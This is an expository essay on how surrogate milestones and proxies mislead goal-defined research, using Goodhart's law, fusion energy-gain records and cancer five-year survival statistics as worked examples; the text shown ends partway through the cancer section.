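# Surrogate milestones in goal-defined research: fusion gain, cancer survival, dementia biomarkers and AI alignment tests

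## What surrogate milestones are and how they can mislead

A goal-defined research program pursues a stated practical end, its target outcome, and succeeds only if that outcome comes about. Fusion energy research, for example, aims for electricity from a fusion plant, and cancer medicine aims for longer lives for people with cancer. Dementia research and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably act as intended) are also goal-defined programs. Target outcomes tend to be far off or hard to see, so researchers report progress on an intermediate measure that stands in for the outcome. Such a measure is a surrogate milestone, or surrogate for short. Outside medicine, much of the literature calls it a proxy.

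Suppose a town wants its river to be fit to swim in. The target outcome is people swimming without falling ill afterwards. Each week the town reports the number of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that travels with sewage, in a bottle of water taken from under the main bridge. The council cares about this count only because a low one has usually meant little sewage, and little sewage has meant few sick swimmers.

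Medicine has the most exact vocabulary for surrogate milestones. The FDA, the American drug regulator, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute, in a clinical trial, for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers expect it to predict the benefit to patients rather than measure it. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. A new drug for high blood pressure therefore only had to lower blood pressure to be accepted as effective.

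### Why programs need them

The river town would struggle to replace its bottle test with a direct count of sick swimmers. New sewers take fifteen years to build, but the council has to approve money for them every year. Hardly anyone swims there now, so there are too few illnesses to count, and inviting people to swim to see who gets sick would put them at risk.

*Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (Esteban, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) lists rarity, long follow-up, ethical limits, cost and logistics as the reasons for using a surrogate. One of its examples is vaccines against group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill newborns. The infection is uncommon enough that a trial measuring cases directly would have to enroll a great many mothers and run for a long time. One late-stage trial is therefore exploring approval based on safety and immune markers, such as an antibody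 level that may predict protection.

Waiting also costs money, which discourages investors. The Institute for Progress, in *Proxy Praxis* (2025), cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that each year cut from the wait before a drug reaches the market raised research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Cancers differ in more than the length of their trials, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is unsurprising. A field that reported nothing until it reached its target outcome would have trouble raising money, and its researchers couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in the meantime.

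### Four ways to be misled

If the town's figures improve sharply, the river may be getting safer. But the figures can also improve in at least four ways that leave the swimmers no better off.

A boundary error occurs when a measure looks good because it leaves out part of the system on which the target outcome depends. The treatment works might correctly report, for example, that it removes 99 percent of the bacteria in the sewage it handles. But in heavy rain, a third of the town's sewage never reaches the works and spills over a weir into the river, so the figure is of little use to someone deciding whether to swim on a wet weekend.

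The town could also change where it samples. Five sites on the main channel average 900 bacteria per 100 milliliters. The council adds five more on clean streams above the town, which average 100, and the reported average drops to 500, the limit for bathing, although the water at every site is as dirty as before. In a selection error like this, the measure improves because people have changed what they count. This can happen without bad faith, since more sampling sites are usually a good thing, so it is easy to miss.

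A subtler problem is causal bypass, in which an intervention moves the marker without moving the outcome. If the town drips chlorine into the river just above the bridge, the *E. coli* count collapses because the bacteria die easily in chlorine, but some of the parasites that make swimmers ill survive it well. Most *E. coli* are harmless, and the count used to rise and fall with the illnesses only because the bacteria came down the same pipe as the dangerous germs. Killing the *E. coli* but not the parasites breaks that link. The intervention can also cause harm that the marker doesn't measure. For example, the chlorine might inflame swimmers' eyes.

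Rewarding people for improving a surrogate can also make it misleading. Suppose the council ties the works manager's bonus to the *E. coli* count. Sunlight kills *E. coli*, so water tests cleaner on a bright afternoon than at dawn, and after a year or two most of the samples come from bright afternoons. The count was a decent guide before the bonus depended on it. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize for the measure. The manager produced a selection error, but could as easily have used chlorine. Optimization makes the other errors more likely too, because cleaning a river is expensive and most of the cheap ways to lower the count leave the river as it was.

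### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law started as a joke about British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, tells the story in the memoir *Whither Now?*. The Bank had asked Goodhart to estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank saw this as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending, because if money holdings responded predictably to interest rates, it could manage them with interest rates alone. The Treasury feared a credit explosion but gave way, and the new system began in 1971.

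Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of system, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive rates. Some borrowers could arguably profit just by depositing the money they had borrowed. The relationship continued to hold for a narrower definition of money. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

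Goodhart turned that observation into a footnote, which he described as "jocular", for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities.

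According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's footnote. In a schools experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors whose fees depended on pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the answers to specific items on it. This made the scores worthless as a measure and also made the lessons worse.

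*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither law depends on an intent to cheat. It collects cases from economics, machine learning, ecology and neuroscience, many of which involve nothing capable of forming an intention. It finds that in each case something pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy, which creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge. Other forces can hold this pressure in check, and the failure is often only partial.

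### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by mechanism, into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

The regressional variant is the simplest, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable. If a proxy equals the target plus random noise, then choosing whatever has a high proxy score means choosing partly for high noise. Suppose the river town runs short pilots of many possible treatments, whose true benefits follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. Each pilot's score is the true benefit plus an independent error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. If one treatment scores 80, its expected true benefit is 65, because on average half of the 30 points above the mean are error.

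The score is 30 points above the mean, and those 30 points are the sum of two parts, real merit and luck. Before the pilot, the two parts had exactly the same spread, so nothing favors one over the other as the explanation, and the best estimate gives each of them 15. The expected true benefit is 65, only half as far above the mean as the score. For bell-shaped quantities in general:

expected target = mean + ρ² × (score − mean), where ρ² = target variance ÷ (target variance + noise variance)

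Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. With equal variances, ρ² is one half, although ρ is about 0.71, which many people would call a strong correlation.

Testing more pilots widens the gap between the best score and its true benefit. The best score among 100 pilots will be about 35 points above the mean on average, with a true benefit about 18 above it. Among 10,000 pilots the figures are about 54 and 27. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same model for AI benchmark scores and calls the noise share of the gain "pure gaming". That seems too harsh here, because the winner among 10,000 has a larger true benefit on average than the winner among 100, and the proxy is arguably as good at the top of the range as in the middle. The winner does less good than its score suggests, but this error can be corrected. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, treats this variant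 as probably the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayes' rule to mark them down, as in the calculation above.

This reassuring result depends on the discrepancy being normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same sum of goal and discrepancy and find only a very weak effect in that case. But when huge discrepancies, though still rare, are much more common than a bell curve allows, and the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there is a bad sign. It is hard to know in advance which case applies, because a modest set of past observations reveals least about extreme errors.

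In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system beyond the range where the relationship between surrogate and goal holds. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so a rule that correctly links measured wind to damage in ordinary weather can fail in the worst storms. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at the extremes. In other cases it was always more complicated, but a straight line fit the observed range.

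The causal variant arises when an intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. The simplest case is a teacher who alters the grades in the book, which raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. The town's chlorine is an example of it, so causal bypass belongs to this variant. The problem can arise even when nobody has made an honest mistake. For example, a planner who understands the wind over a plain perfectly can still spoil the forecast by building enough windmills to slow the wind.

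The adversarial variant arises because other people have goals of their own. John and colleagues recount that French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for dead rats in 1902. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for the tails alone. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the income. When the program ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

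This scheme has no separate category for boundary and selection errors, since both can occur when nobody is optimizing anything. The scheme also allows for useful surrogates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, states that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. It calls for validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. This test is much harder to pass than a check for correlation in old data, which Goodhart's equation for broad money had passed.

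### Reached, necessary, near

The town later announces that its count has fallen from 10,000 to 900. That announcement can imply three different claims, which need different evidence.

Whether the town reached the figure is a question of sound measurement. It depends on whether the laboratory handled the bottle properly and whether the result repeats. A skeptic can ask for another sample.

Whether safe swimming requires a low count depends on facts about the river. A low count may be less necessary than it looks, because a flock of geese can push the count over the limit while posing less danger to swimmers than the same count from human sewage would. Even if a low count is necessary, other conditions may be too, such as an end to the spills in heavy rain.

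How near the town is to its goal depends on how much work remains and how hard it is, and the count measures neither. Arguments about milestones often go wrong when a critic doubts that the goal is close and a defender replies with proof that the measurement was sound, because both can be right. Suppose the drop from 10,000 to 900 came from mending one broken pipe, which took a month, and the drop from 900 to the limit of 500 requires the new sewers, which will take fifteen years. The count would have fallen 96 percent of the way to the limit with nearly all the work still to do.

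## Fusion energy: gain records and the distance to a power plant

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a nucleus of each fuses, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together carry about 3 trillionths of a joule, four fifths of it in the neutron. A power plant would stop the neutrons in a thick wall and use the heat to make steam, which would drive a turbine to generate electricity for sale. Nobody has built one yet, so the field reports much of its progress as energy gain, the energy fusion releases divided by the energy put in, though "energy put in" has several meanings.

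Nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide at very high speed. The fuel must therefore be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber, holds a thin plasma in magnetic fields for seconds at a time. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny capsule of fuel, which fuses in the instant before it flies apart. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to heat the inside of a small metal can, and X-rays from the can crush the capsule.

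### Lawson's conditions

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out the conditions a plasma must meet to be a useful source of power. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, starting with temperature. A hot plasma loses energy as X-rays. It also heats itself, because the helium nuclei produced by fusion can stay in the plasma and pass on their energy, while the neutrons escape. The rates of heating and X-ray loss both grow with the square of the density, so temperature alone determines which is larger. Self-heating exceeds the X-ray loss only above a temperature of 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees Celsius.

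Lawson then turned to density and time. The energy needed to heat a plasma rises in proportion to its density *n* and its temperature *T*. The fusion energy it releases rises with the square of the density, because two nuclei have to meet, and with the time *τ* for which the plasma stays hot. Dividing one by the other, and ignoring the X-rays, gives

fusion energy ÷ heating energy = *nτ* × (reactivity × energy per reaction) ÷ 12*T*

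where reactivity measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. At a given temperature, then, only the product *nτ* matters, and a plasma twice as dense needs to last only half as long. This is why a laser capsule can get by with less than a billionth of a second. In a steady plasma, *τ* becomes the energy confinement time, the time the plasma would take to leak as much heat as it contains.

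The Lawson criteria are the minimum temperature and *nτ* required. Lawson set the gain at 2 because he assumed that machinery could convert a third of the heat back into useful energy. At that gain, each unit of energy put in yields three units of heat, the original unit plus two from fusion, and converting a third of that heat replaces the unit put in. His condition therefore depended partly on equipment outside the plasma. Physicists now usually use the term for ignition, a condition on the plasma alone, in which self-heating covers all the losses and outside heating can stop.

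The triple product is a plasma's density × temperature × confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that an ideal deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³ to release as much energy as it absorbs from outside. Ignition requires about six times that.

### Four kinds of gain

Wurzel and Hsu distinguish four gains, which differ mainly in how much of the machine they include. The last column of the table shows them for one NIF shot on December 5, 2022.

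| Measure | Energy out | Energy in | NIF, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion energy | Energy the fuel absorbs | About 170 |
| Scientific gain (*Q*) | Fusion energy | Energy delivered to the target or plasma chamber | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion energy | Electricity drawn from the grid | About 0.01 |
| Engineering gain | Electricity left over for the grid | Electricity the plant uses to run the reaction | About −0.99 |

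In that shot the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) and the capsule released 3.15 MJ. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that less than 1 percent of the laser energy typically reaches the fuel in this kind of target, which makes the fuel gain very large. But the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion released. The engineering gain assumes that a steam turbine, which NIF doesn't have, would have recovered about 2 MJ of electricity.

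The definition of "break-even" varies just as much. Sandia National Laboratories' *MagLIF output increases by order of magnitude* defines it by the energy invested in the fuel, a much easier test than NIF's. In 2021, a capsule hit by the OMEGA laser in Rochester, New York, released more fusion energy than the heat energy in its burning center, but that was only about 2 percent of the energy the laser had delivered.

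All four gains are useful. A physicist who wants to know whether a capsule worked can reasonably ignore how much electricity the laser used, since a more efficient laser would use less. But treating scientific gain as the gain of a power plant is a boundary error.

### The records at NIF and JET

On August 8, 2021, NIF delivered 1.9 MJ of laser light and got about 1.3 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 0.7. Whether this counts as ignition depends on the definition. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, also titled *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explains that the shot met one accepted definition: the capsule's hot center had begun to heat itself strongly enough for the burn to spread into the colder fuel around it. A 1997 National Academies review instead required fusion energy to exceed laser energy, and the shot fell about 30 percent short of that. The first definition seems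 to mark the more important physical change. A February 2021 shot with the same laser energy had yielded only about an eighth as much fusion energy.

The December 2022 shot met both definitions. The Physics World headline, *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first*, was accurate for energy measured at the target. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls had predicted some sixty years earlier that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough to create fusion conditions. NIF used two million joules when it succeeded.

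NIF set its record on April 7, 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser light produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) still listed 8.6 MJ as the record in March 2026. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the shot as a retest of a design that had yielded 5 MJ, and attributes the higher yield to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

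A record also measures only the best of many shots, but a power plant's output would depend on the average. By May 2025 NIF had exceeded a gain of 1 eight times, with an average gain of 2.1 across those eight shots. Together they released about 36 MJ of fusion energy, as much heat as a two-kilowatt electric heater gives off in five hours.

The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak near Oxford in England, set its records for gain and energy in different shots. In 1997 it reached a scientific gain of 0.63, producing 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 26 MW of heating. That was still the highest tokamak gain in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 compilation. In October 2023 JET released 69 megajoules (MJ) in one shot, roughly five times the energy of the 1997 shot, but at a gain of 0.37. The later shot released more energy because it lasted longer, though at lower power.

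The 2023 experiments were designed to test long pulses and operating methods for JET's successor, not to set a gain record. Athina Kappatou, one of the task force leaders, called the energy record "actually a by-product", according to World Nuclear News' *New world record set in JET's final fusion experiments*. A power plant would need both high gain and long operation, so neither record alone shows which plasma was closer to meeting a plant's requirements.

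### What a laser plant would need

Suppose a plant feeds 100 MJ of electricity into a laser that is 10 percent efficient. The target receives 10 MJ. If the gain is 25, fusion releases 250 MJ of heat, and a steam turbine at 40 percent efficiency turns that into 100 MJ of electricity. The plant has paid for its next shot and has nothing to sell. In general, a laser plant breaks even when

laser efficiency × gain × heat-to-electricity efficiency = 1

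and earns money only above that. (The laser light ends up as heat too, which lowers the threshold here from 25 to 24.) NIF's laser turns only about 0.7 percent of its electricity into light on the target. With that laser, the gain would have to exceed roughly 370.

A commercial plant must do better than break even. Wurzel and Hsu suggest as a rule of thumb that gain times driver efficiency should be at least 10, which means a gain of about 100 for a laser plant. The plant could then sell about three units of electricity for every unit it fed back to the laser. For magnetic machines, which heat their plasma more efficiently, the required gain is about 20.

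NIF's record gain of 4.13 is therefore about a sixth of the gain needed to break even with a laser that is 10 percent efficient, and about one twenty-fourth of the gain needed for a practical plant. Brunton (2026) told the facility's users in *National Ignition Facility Update* that a planned upgrade would raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ and the yield above 30 MJ. That would be a gain of about 12. With enough funding, the upgraded laser would start operating in 2032.

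### When the triple product misleads

Unlike gain, the triple product describes the plasma closely, but plasmas with the same triple product can have very different gains. This is because density and confinement time can substitute for each other freely, but temperature can't substitute for either. Temperature has to stay within a range, roughly 10 to 30 keV for a magnetically confined plasma of deuterium and tritium. Above that range, extra heat raises the triple product faster than it raises the fusion power.

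The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in Princeton, New Jersey, holds the tokamak record for triple product, 7.9 × 10²⁰, from a shot in February 1995. JET's highest-gain shot of 1997 reached 4.7 × 10²⁰. Yet the TFTR shot had a gain of only 0.16, against JET's 0.63. Wurzel and Hsu attribute TFTR's record to the shot's exceptionally high temperature, 43 keV. The two shots differed in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap in gain. But TFTR itself had reached a higher gain, 0.28, the year before, with a triple product a third lower.

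A high triple product can also be misleading when the plasma is too cold. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, crushes magnetized fuel with a huge electric current. A 2018 shot reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, level with the line for a scientific gain of 1 on Wurzel and Hsu's chart of records over time. But that line assumes a plasma at about 20 keV. MagLIF's was at 2.6 keV, too cold for self-heating to exceed the energy lost as X-rays even in Lawson's ideal case.

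At NIF, the triple product stopped rising with gain once the fuel ignited. A shot in August 2017 had a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² and a gain of 0.03. The August 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product, 1.6 × 10²², but more than twenty times the gain. The ignited fuel blew itself apart sooner, so the time factor in the triple product fell from 154 trillionths of a second to 89. Wurzel and Hsu found that the triple product declines further in the best later shots, and they stopped plotting NIF on their triple-product chart after 2021. This is a clear example of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and it happened without anyone gaming the measure.

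Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a fusion concept sometimes inflate the number, especially in unpublished material, by using the pulse length in place of the energy confinement time. For a plasma that lasts one second but loses its heat every hundredth of a second, this makes the number a hundred times too high. They also reject combining the best temperature from one shot with the best density and confinement time from a different kind of shot.

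### ITER's "500 MW from 50 MW"

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is meant to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a scientific gain of 10. Wurzel and Hsu's update gives 2039 as the date for that performance. For years, publicity and news stories described the goal simply as producing ten times as much power as goes in. The journalist Steven Krivit objected that this led readers and politicians to think the whole installation would draw only 50 MW. He put the real electrical demand at about 300 MW.

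The 50 MW is the heat that enters the plasma. At the 70 percent efficiency Wurzel and Hsu treat as typical for magnetic machines, the heating systems would draw about 71 MW. If ITER had a steam turbine, its 550 MW of total heat could make about 220 MW of electricity. That is well more than the heating systems need but less than Krivit's figure for the whole site, which includes power to run pumps and keep the magnets extremely cold.

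ITER's defenders reply that fusion physicists have long used *Q* in this sense, and that ITER is an experiment with no turbine and no electricity to sell. Both points are fair. A gain of 10 would be about sixteen times JET's best and would show that a plasma can supply most of its own heat. The objection applies only to the shortened version, which was wrong about the machine as a whole.

### Company records in 2026

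Private companies often report figures from much earlier in the physics. Fuse Energy Technologies, in California, announced in August 2026 that it had produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, the most by any commercial fusion company, according to Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*. If the fuel was deuterium and tritium, each neutron stands for one reaction, and the shot released

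1.27 × 10¹² × 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules ≈ 3.6 joules

That would lift a liter of water about 37 centimeters. With deuterium alone, it would be about 1.5 joules. Either amount is a few millionths of the roughly one million joules that a machine of this class uses per shot. The comparison with other companies also leaves out NIF, whose record shot released more than two million times as many neutrons. Fuse built the machine as a neutron source for research and radiation testing, so these figures don't make it a failure, but a neutron record of this size is almost no evidence about generating electricity.

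MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion, a Canadian company that heats plasma by compressing it, announced a "world first" in October 2026 after passing 1 keV, which is less than a quarter of Lawson's minimum. The Soviet T-3 tokamak had electrons at that temperature in 1969, so the novelty must be in the method. The result still looks like real progress for the company. In its best earlier compression experiment, the density rose almost two-hundredfold, but the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts because heat leaked out faster than compression could add it. By June 2026, General Fusion (2026) was reporting heating from compression and progress toward 1 keV.

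The American company Helion reports in *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* that its machine's first pulse with deuterium and tritium gave ten times the neutron signal of typical pulses with deuterium alone, "an instant record" for the machine. Deuterium fuses far more readily with tritium than with itself, so a large jump was likely even if the plasma had not improved.

### The case for tracking gain

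A fusion power plant needs enough gain, because better turbines and cheaper construction won't help if the plasma gives back too little energy. The gain required depends on the plant's other parts, and in principle it can be below 1. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that if a plant could recover 95 percent of its output energy as electricity and turn 90 percent of the electricity it recycles into heating, a scientific gain of 0.5 would leave some electricity to sell. Steam turbines convert a much smaller share of the energy into electricity, so most designs need a gain well above 1.

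The long rise in the triple product was also real. ZETA, a British machine of 1957, reached 9 × 10¹⁴, and TFTR's record is almost 900,000 times higher. TFTR's plasma was less dense than ZETA's, but it was nearly 500 times hotter and held its heat 2,800 times longer, which fusion researchers spent four decades learning to achieve. Even with JET's 1997 shot in place of TFTR's overheated one, the improvement is more than 500,000-fold. Tokamaks have not beaten TFTR's figure since, but researchers continued with work such as JET's long pulses, which hardly affects the triple product.

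The US government built NIF for weapons research, so its electricity use is a poor measure of its success. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says it uses NIF to recreate some of the conditions of a nuclear detonation without a nuclear test. In October 2025 the laboratory used a 3.6 MJ shot to bombard weapons-grade plutonium with neutrons, to help check that warheads would survive a nuclear attack. An efficient laser would have added little to that work. The 300 MJ of electricity matters only when someone cites NIF's gain as evidence about power plants.

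Wurzel and Hsu treat gain as one of three equally important lines of progress, along with economics and social acceptance, and warn against over- or under-emphasizing any of them. They also note that most private companies have chosen approaches that have so far reached lower temperatures and *nτ* than tokamaks or lasers, because the companies expect them to be cheaper or easier to deploy. If the companies are right, the leaders on gain may not be the first to sell electricity.

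### What no gain record measures

Gain describes a single shot, but a power plant would have to fire repeatedly. To supply 1,000 MW of heat, it would have to repeat NIF's record shot about 116 times a second. NIF took almost two and a half years to produce its first eight shots with a gain above 1. Brunton's long-range plan includes a successor to NIF in the 2040s with yields above 200 MJ. At 200 MJ per shot, supplying the same heat would still take about five shots a second.

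Materials also wear out. Debris has damaged NIF's optics, and the laboratory has lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes the equipment, so NIF cannot currently deliver the energy that set its record. In a power plant, energetic neutrons would also strike the walls day and night for years.

A shot can set a gain record without making any tritium, a radioactive fuel that decays within decades and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing 1,000 MW of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than most estimates of the world's civilian stock. Designers plan to make tritium by surrounding the reaction with lithium, which yields tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons will escape or hit something else, so the wall has to multiply neutrons as well as catch them.

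Cost may be the hardest condition for a laser plant to meet. A 200 MJ shot would make about 22 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about two dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That has to cover the laser, the building, the staff and the target, which the shot destroys. NIF's precision targets cost far more than two dollars each, and its best result depended partly on an unusually good target. Focused Energy, a German company developing laser fusion, hopes to have its first commercial plant running in 15 years at the earliest, according to Euronews' *Billions are spent on nuclear fusion energy. Will it be worth it?* (2026).

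## Cancer: five-year survival and deaths

Unlike fusion researchers, cancer researchers can already observe their target outcome. Death certificates give a cause of death, so statisticians know roughly how many Americans die of cancer each year and at what ages. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), the press release for its yearly figures, nevertheless led with five-year survival, which had reached 70 percent for the first time. Five-year survival is a surrogate because it can rise for years without anyone living longer.

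### Who is in the denominator

Five-year survival is the share of people diagnosed with cancer who are still alive five years later. Some patients die of other causes in that time, so registries usually report relative survival, which divides the patients' survival by that of similar people in the general population. If 63 percent of patients are alive after five years, compared with 90 percent of people of the same age and sex, their relative survival is 63 ÷ 90, or 70 percent. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), the article on which the press release is based, also matches patients by race, region, socioeconomic status and year of diagnosis.

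Incidence is the number of new cancer diagnoses per 100,000 people in a year, and mortality is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people in a year. Cancer mostly affects older people, so statisticians adjust both rates for age by calculating what they would be in a population with a fixed mix of ages.

The denominator for incidence and mortality rates is the whole population, while for survival rates it is only the people diagnosed with cancer. That smaller group changes whenever doctors look harder for tumors.

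### How survival rises while deaths stay the same

Lead-time bias arises because survival is measured from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies at the same age. In an example from the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, a man with a persistent cough learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies of it at 70, so he does not count as a five-year survivor. If screening had found the tumor when he was 60 and treatment had done nothing, he would still have died at 70, but he would count as a five-year survivor. In a group of such men, earlier diagnosis would raise five-year survival from 0 to 100 percent without extending anyone's life.

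Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm in the person's lifetime. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 people who have symptoms, and 440 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 44 percent. A new test then finds harmless tumors in 2,000 other people, all of whom survive. The survival rate rises to 2,440 out of 3,000, or about 81 percent, but the number of deaths is still 560. The river town made the same selection error when it lowered its average by adding samples from clean streams. Overdiagnosis also harms patients, since some of the 2,000 will have surgery or radiation they never needed. The National Cancer Institute cites estimates that 19 percent of breast cancers and 20 to 50 percent of prostate cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed.

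Length bias arises because slow tumors spend longer than fast ones in the stage when a test can find them but the patient has no symptoms. In a hypothetical town, 100 slow tumors and 100 fast ones become detectable each year. The slow ones take ten years to cause symptoms and the fast ones take one year. On any given day, the town has about 1,000 detectable slow tumors and 100 fast ones, so 91 percent of the patients found by a single round of screening have slow tumors. As a group, the screened patients will outlive patients diagnosed from symptoms even if their treatment is useless. Oke and Fanshawe, in *Cancer statistics*, compare this to surveying the drinkers in a pub at one moment, which catches everyone who stays all night and misses most of those who drop in for a quick half-pint.

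Lead time and length bias both inflate the survival gap between early and late diagnosis, which people often cite to promote screening. The breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen used to say on its website that five-year survival was 98 percent when the cancer was caught early and 23 percent when it wasn't, according to The Conversation's *When talking about cancer screening, survival rates mislead*. Downey (2025), in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, criticizes a recent video in which Nassim Taleb and Emi Gal use a table of survival by stage to make the same case for screening. Screening may well help in some of these cases, but the gap would exist even if it didn't.

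Better scans can reveal that a cancer has spread when older methods would have missed it, which moves the patient into a later stage. This stage migration affects survival rates within each stage. Oke and Fanshawe describe a study by Alvan Feinstein and colleagues of 131 people with lung cancer, in which newer imaging moved 25 patients from stages I and II into stage III. These patients did worse than those who stayed in the early stages but better than those already in stage III, so moving them raised six-month survival in both groups, from about 74 to 84 percent in the early stages and from 36 to 42 percent in stage III. Six-month survival for all 131 patients was 55 percent whichever imaging was used to stage them.

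### Prostate cancer in two countries

Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York and a prostate cancer survivor, once said the chance of surviving the disease was 82 percent in the United States and 44 percent in England. At the time, American doctors found most prostate cancers by screening, while most British patients already had symptoms when they were diagnosed. Oke and Fanshawe note that death rates were almost identical, at 26 per 100,000 men in the United States and 27 in Britain. In the example above, adding harmless tumors raised survival from 44 to 81 percent, so overdiagnosis on that scale could explain nearly all of the gap Giuliani cited. Similar death rates don't prove that treatment was equally good, because dangerous tumors may have been more common in one country.

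British figures later rose in much the same way. In 1971, incidence was 30 per 100,000 and survival was at most 38 percent. By 2016, after a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) had come into use, incidence was 171. If the extra 141 cases were all harmless and treatment had not improved at all, survival would be

(30 × 38% + 141 × 100%) ÷ 171 ≈ 89%

The latest actual figure was 85 percent. But Oke and Fanshawe also get 89 percent by assuming that dangerous cancers had risen to 45 per 100,000 and that survival among those patients had improved to 57 percent. Counting deaths would not tell the scenarios apart either, since both imply about 19 deaths per 100,000 within five years of diagnosis. The usual statistics therefore barely distinguish a scenario with no medical progress from one with a good deal of it.

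Doctors often misread these figures too. The National Cancer Institute describes a 2012 survey in which Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues asked 412 primary care doctors about two imaginary screening tests. Seventy-six percent of the doctors said that improved five-year survival proves a test saves lives, and 81 percent correctly said this of reduced mortality. About half thought that finding more cancers was proof. The doctors were three times as likely to recommend the test supported by survival figures as the one supported by mortality figures. Part of the reason may be that the survival figures are larger. Even a good screening test may lower a person's chance of dying from a particular cancer by less than one percentage point, while lead time alone can raise survival by dozens of points.

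Governments have also inferred lives saved from survival rates. In 2011 the British Department of Health promised to halve the gap in five-year survival between England and the best countries in Europe, and said that reaching the European average would save 5,000 lives a year. Earlier diagnosis could close much of that gap while saving far fewer lives.

### The dispute over American progress

Bailar and Smith (1986) asked in *Progress Against Cancer?* whether the large American research effort since 1950 had worked. They wrote that one could choose measures to convey "any impression from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster". Cancer deaths rose 56 percent between 1962 and 1982, but the increase was 25 percent after adjusting for population growth and 8.7 percent after also adjusting for age. Relative survival rose from 46.8 percent for patients diagnosed in 1973 to 49.2 percent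 for those diagnosed in 1978.

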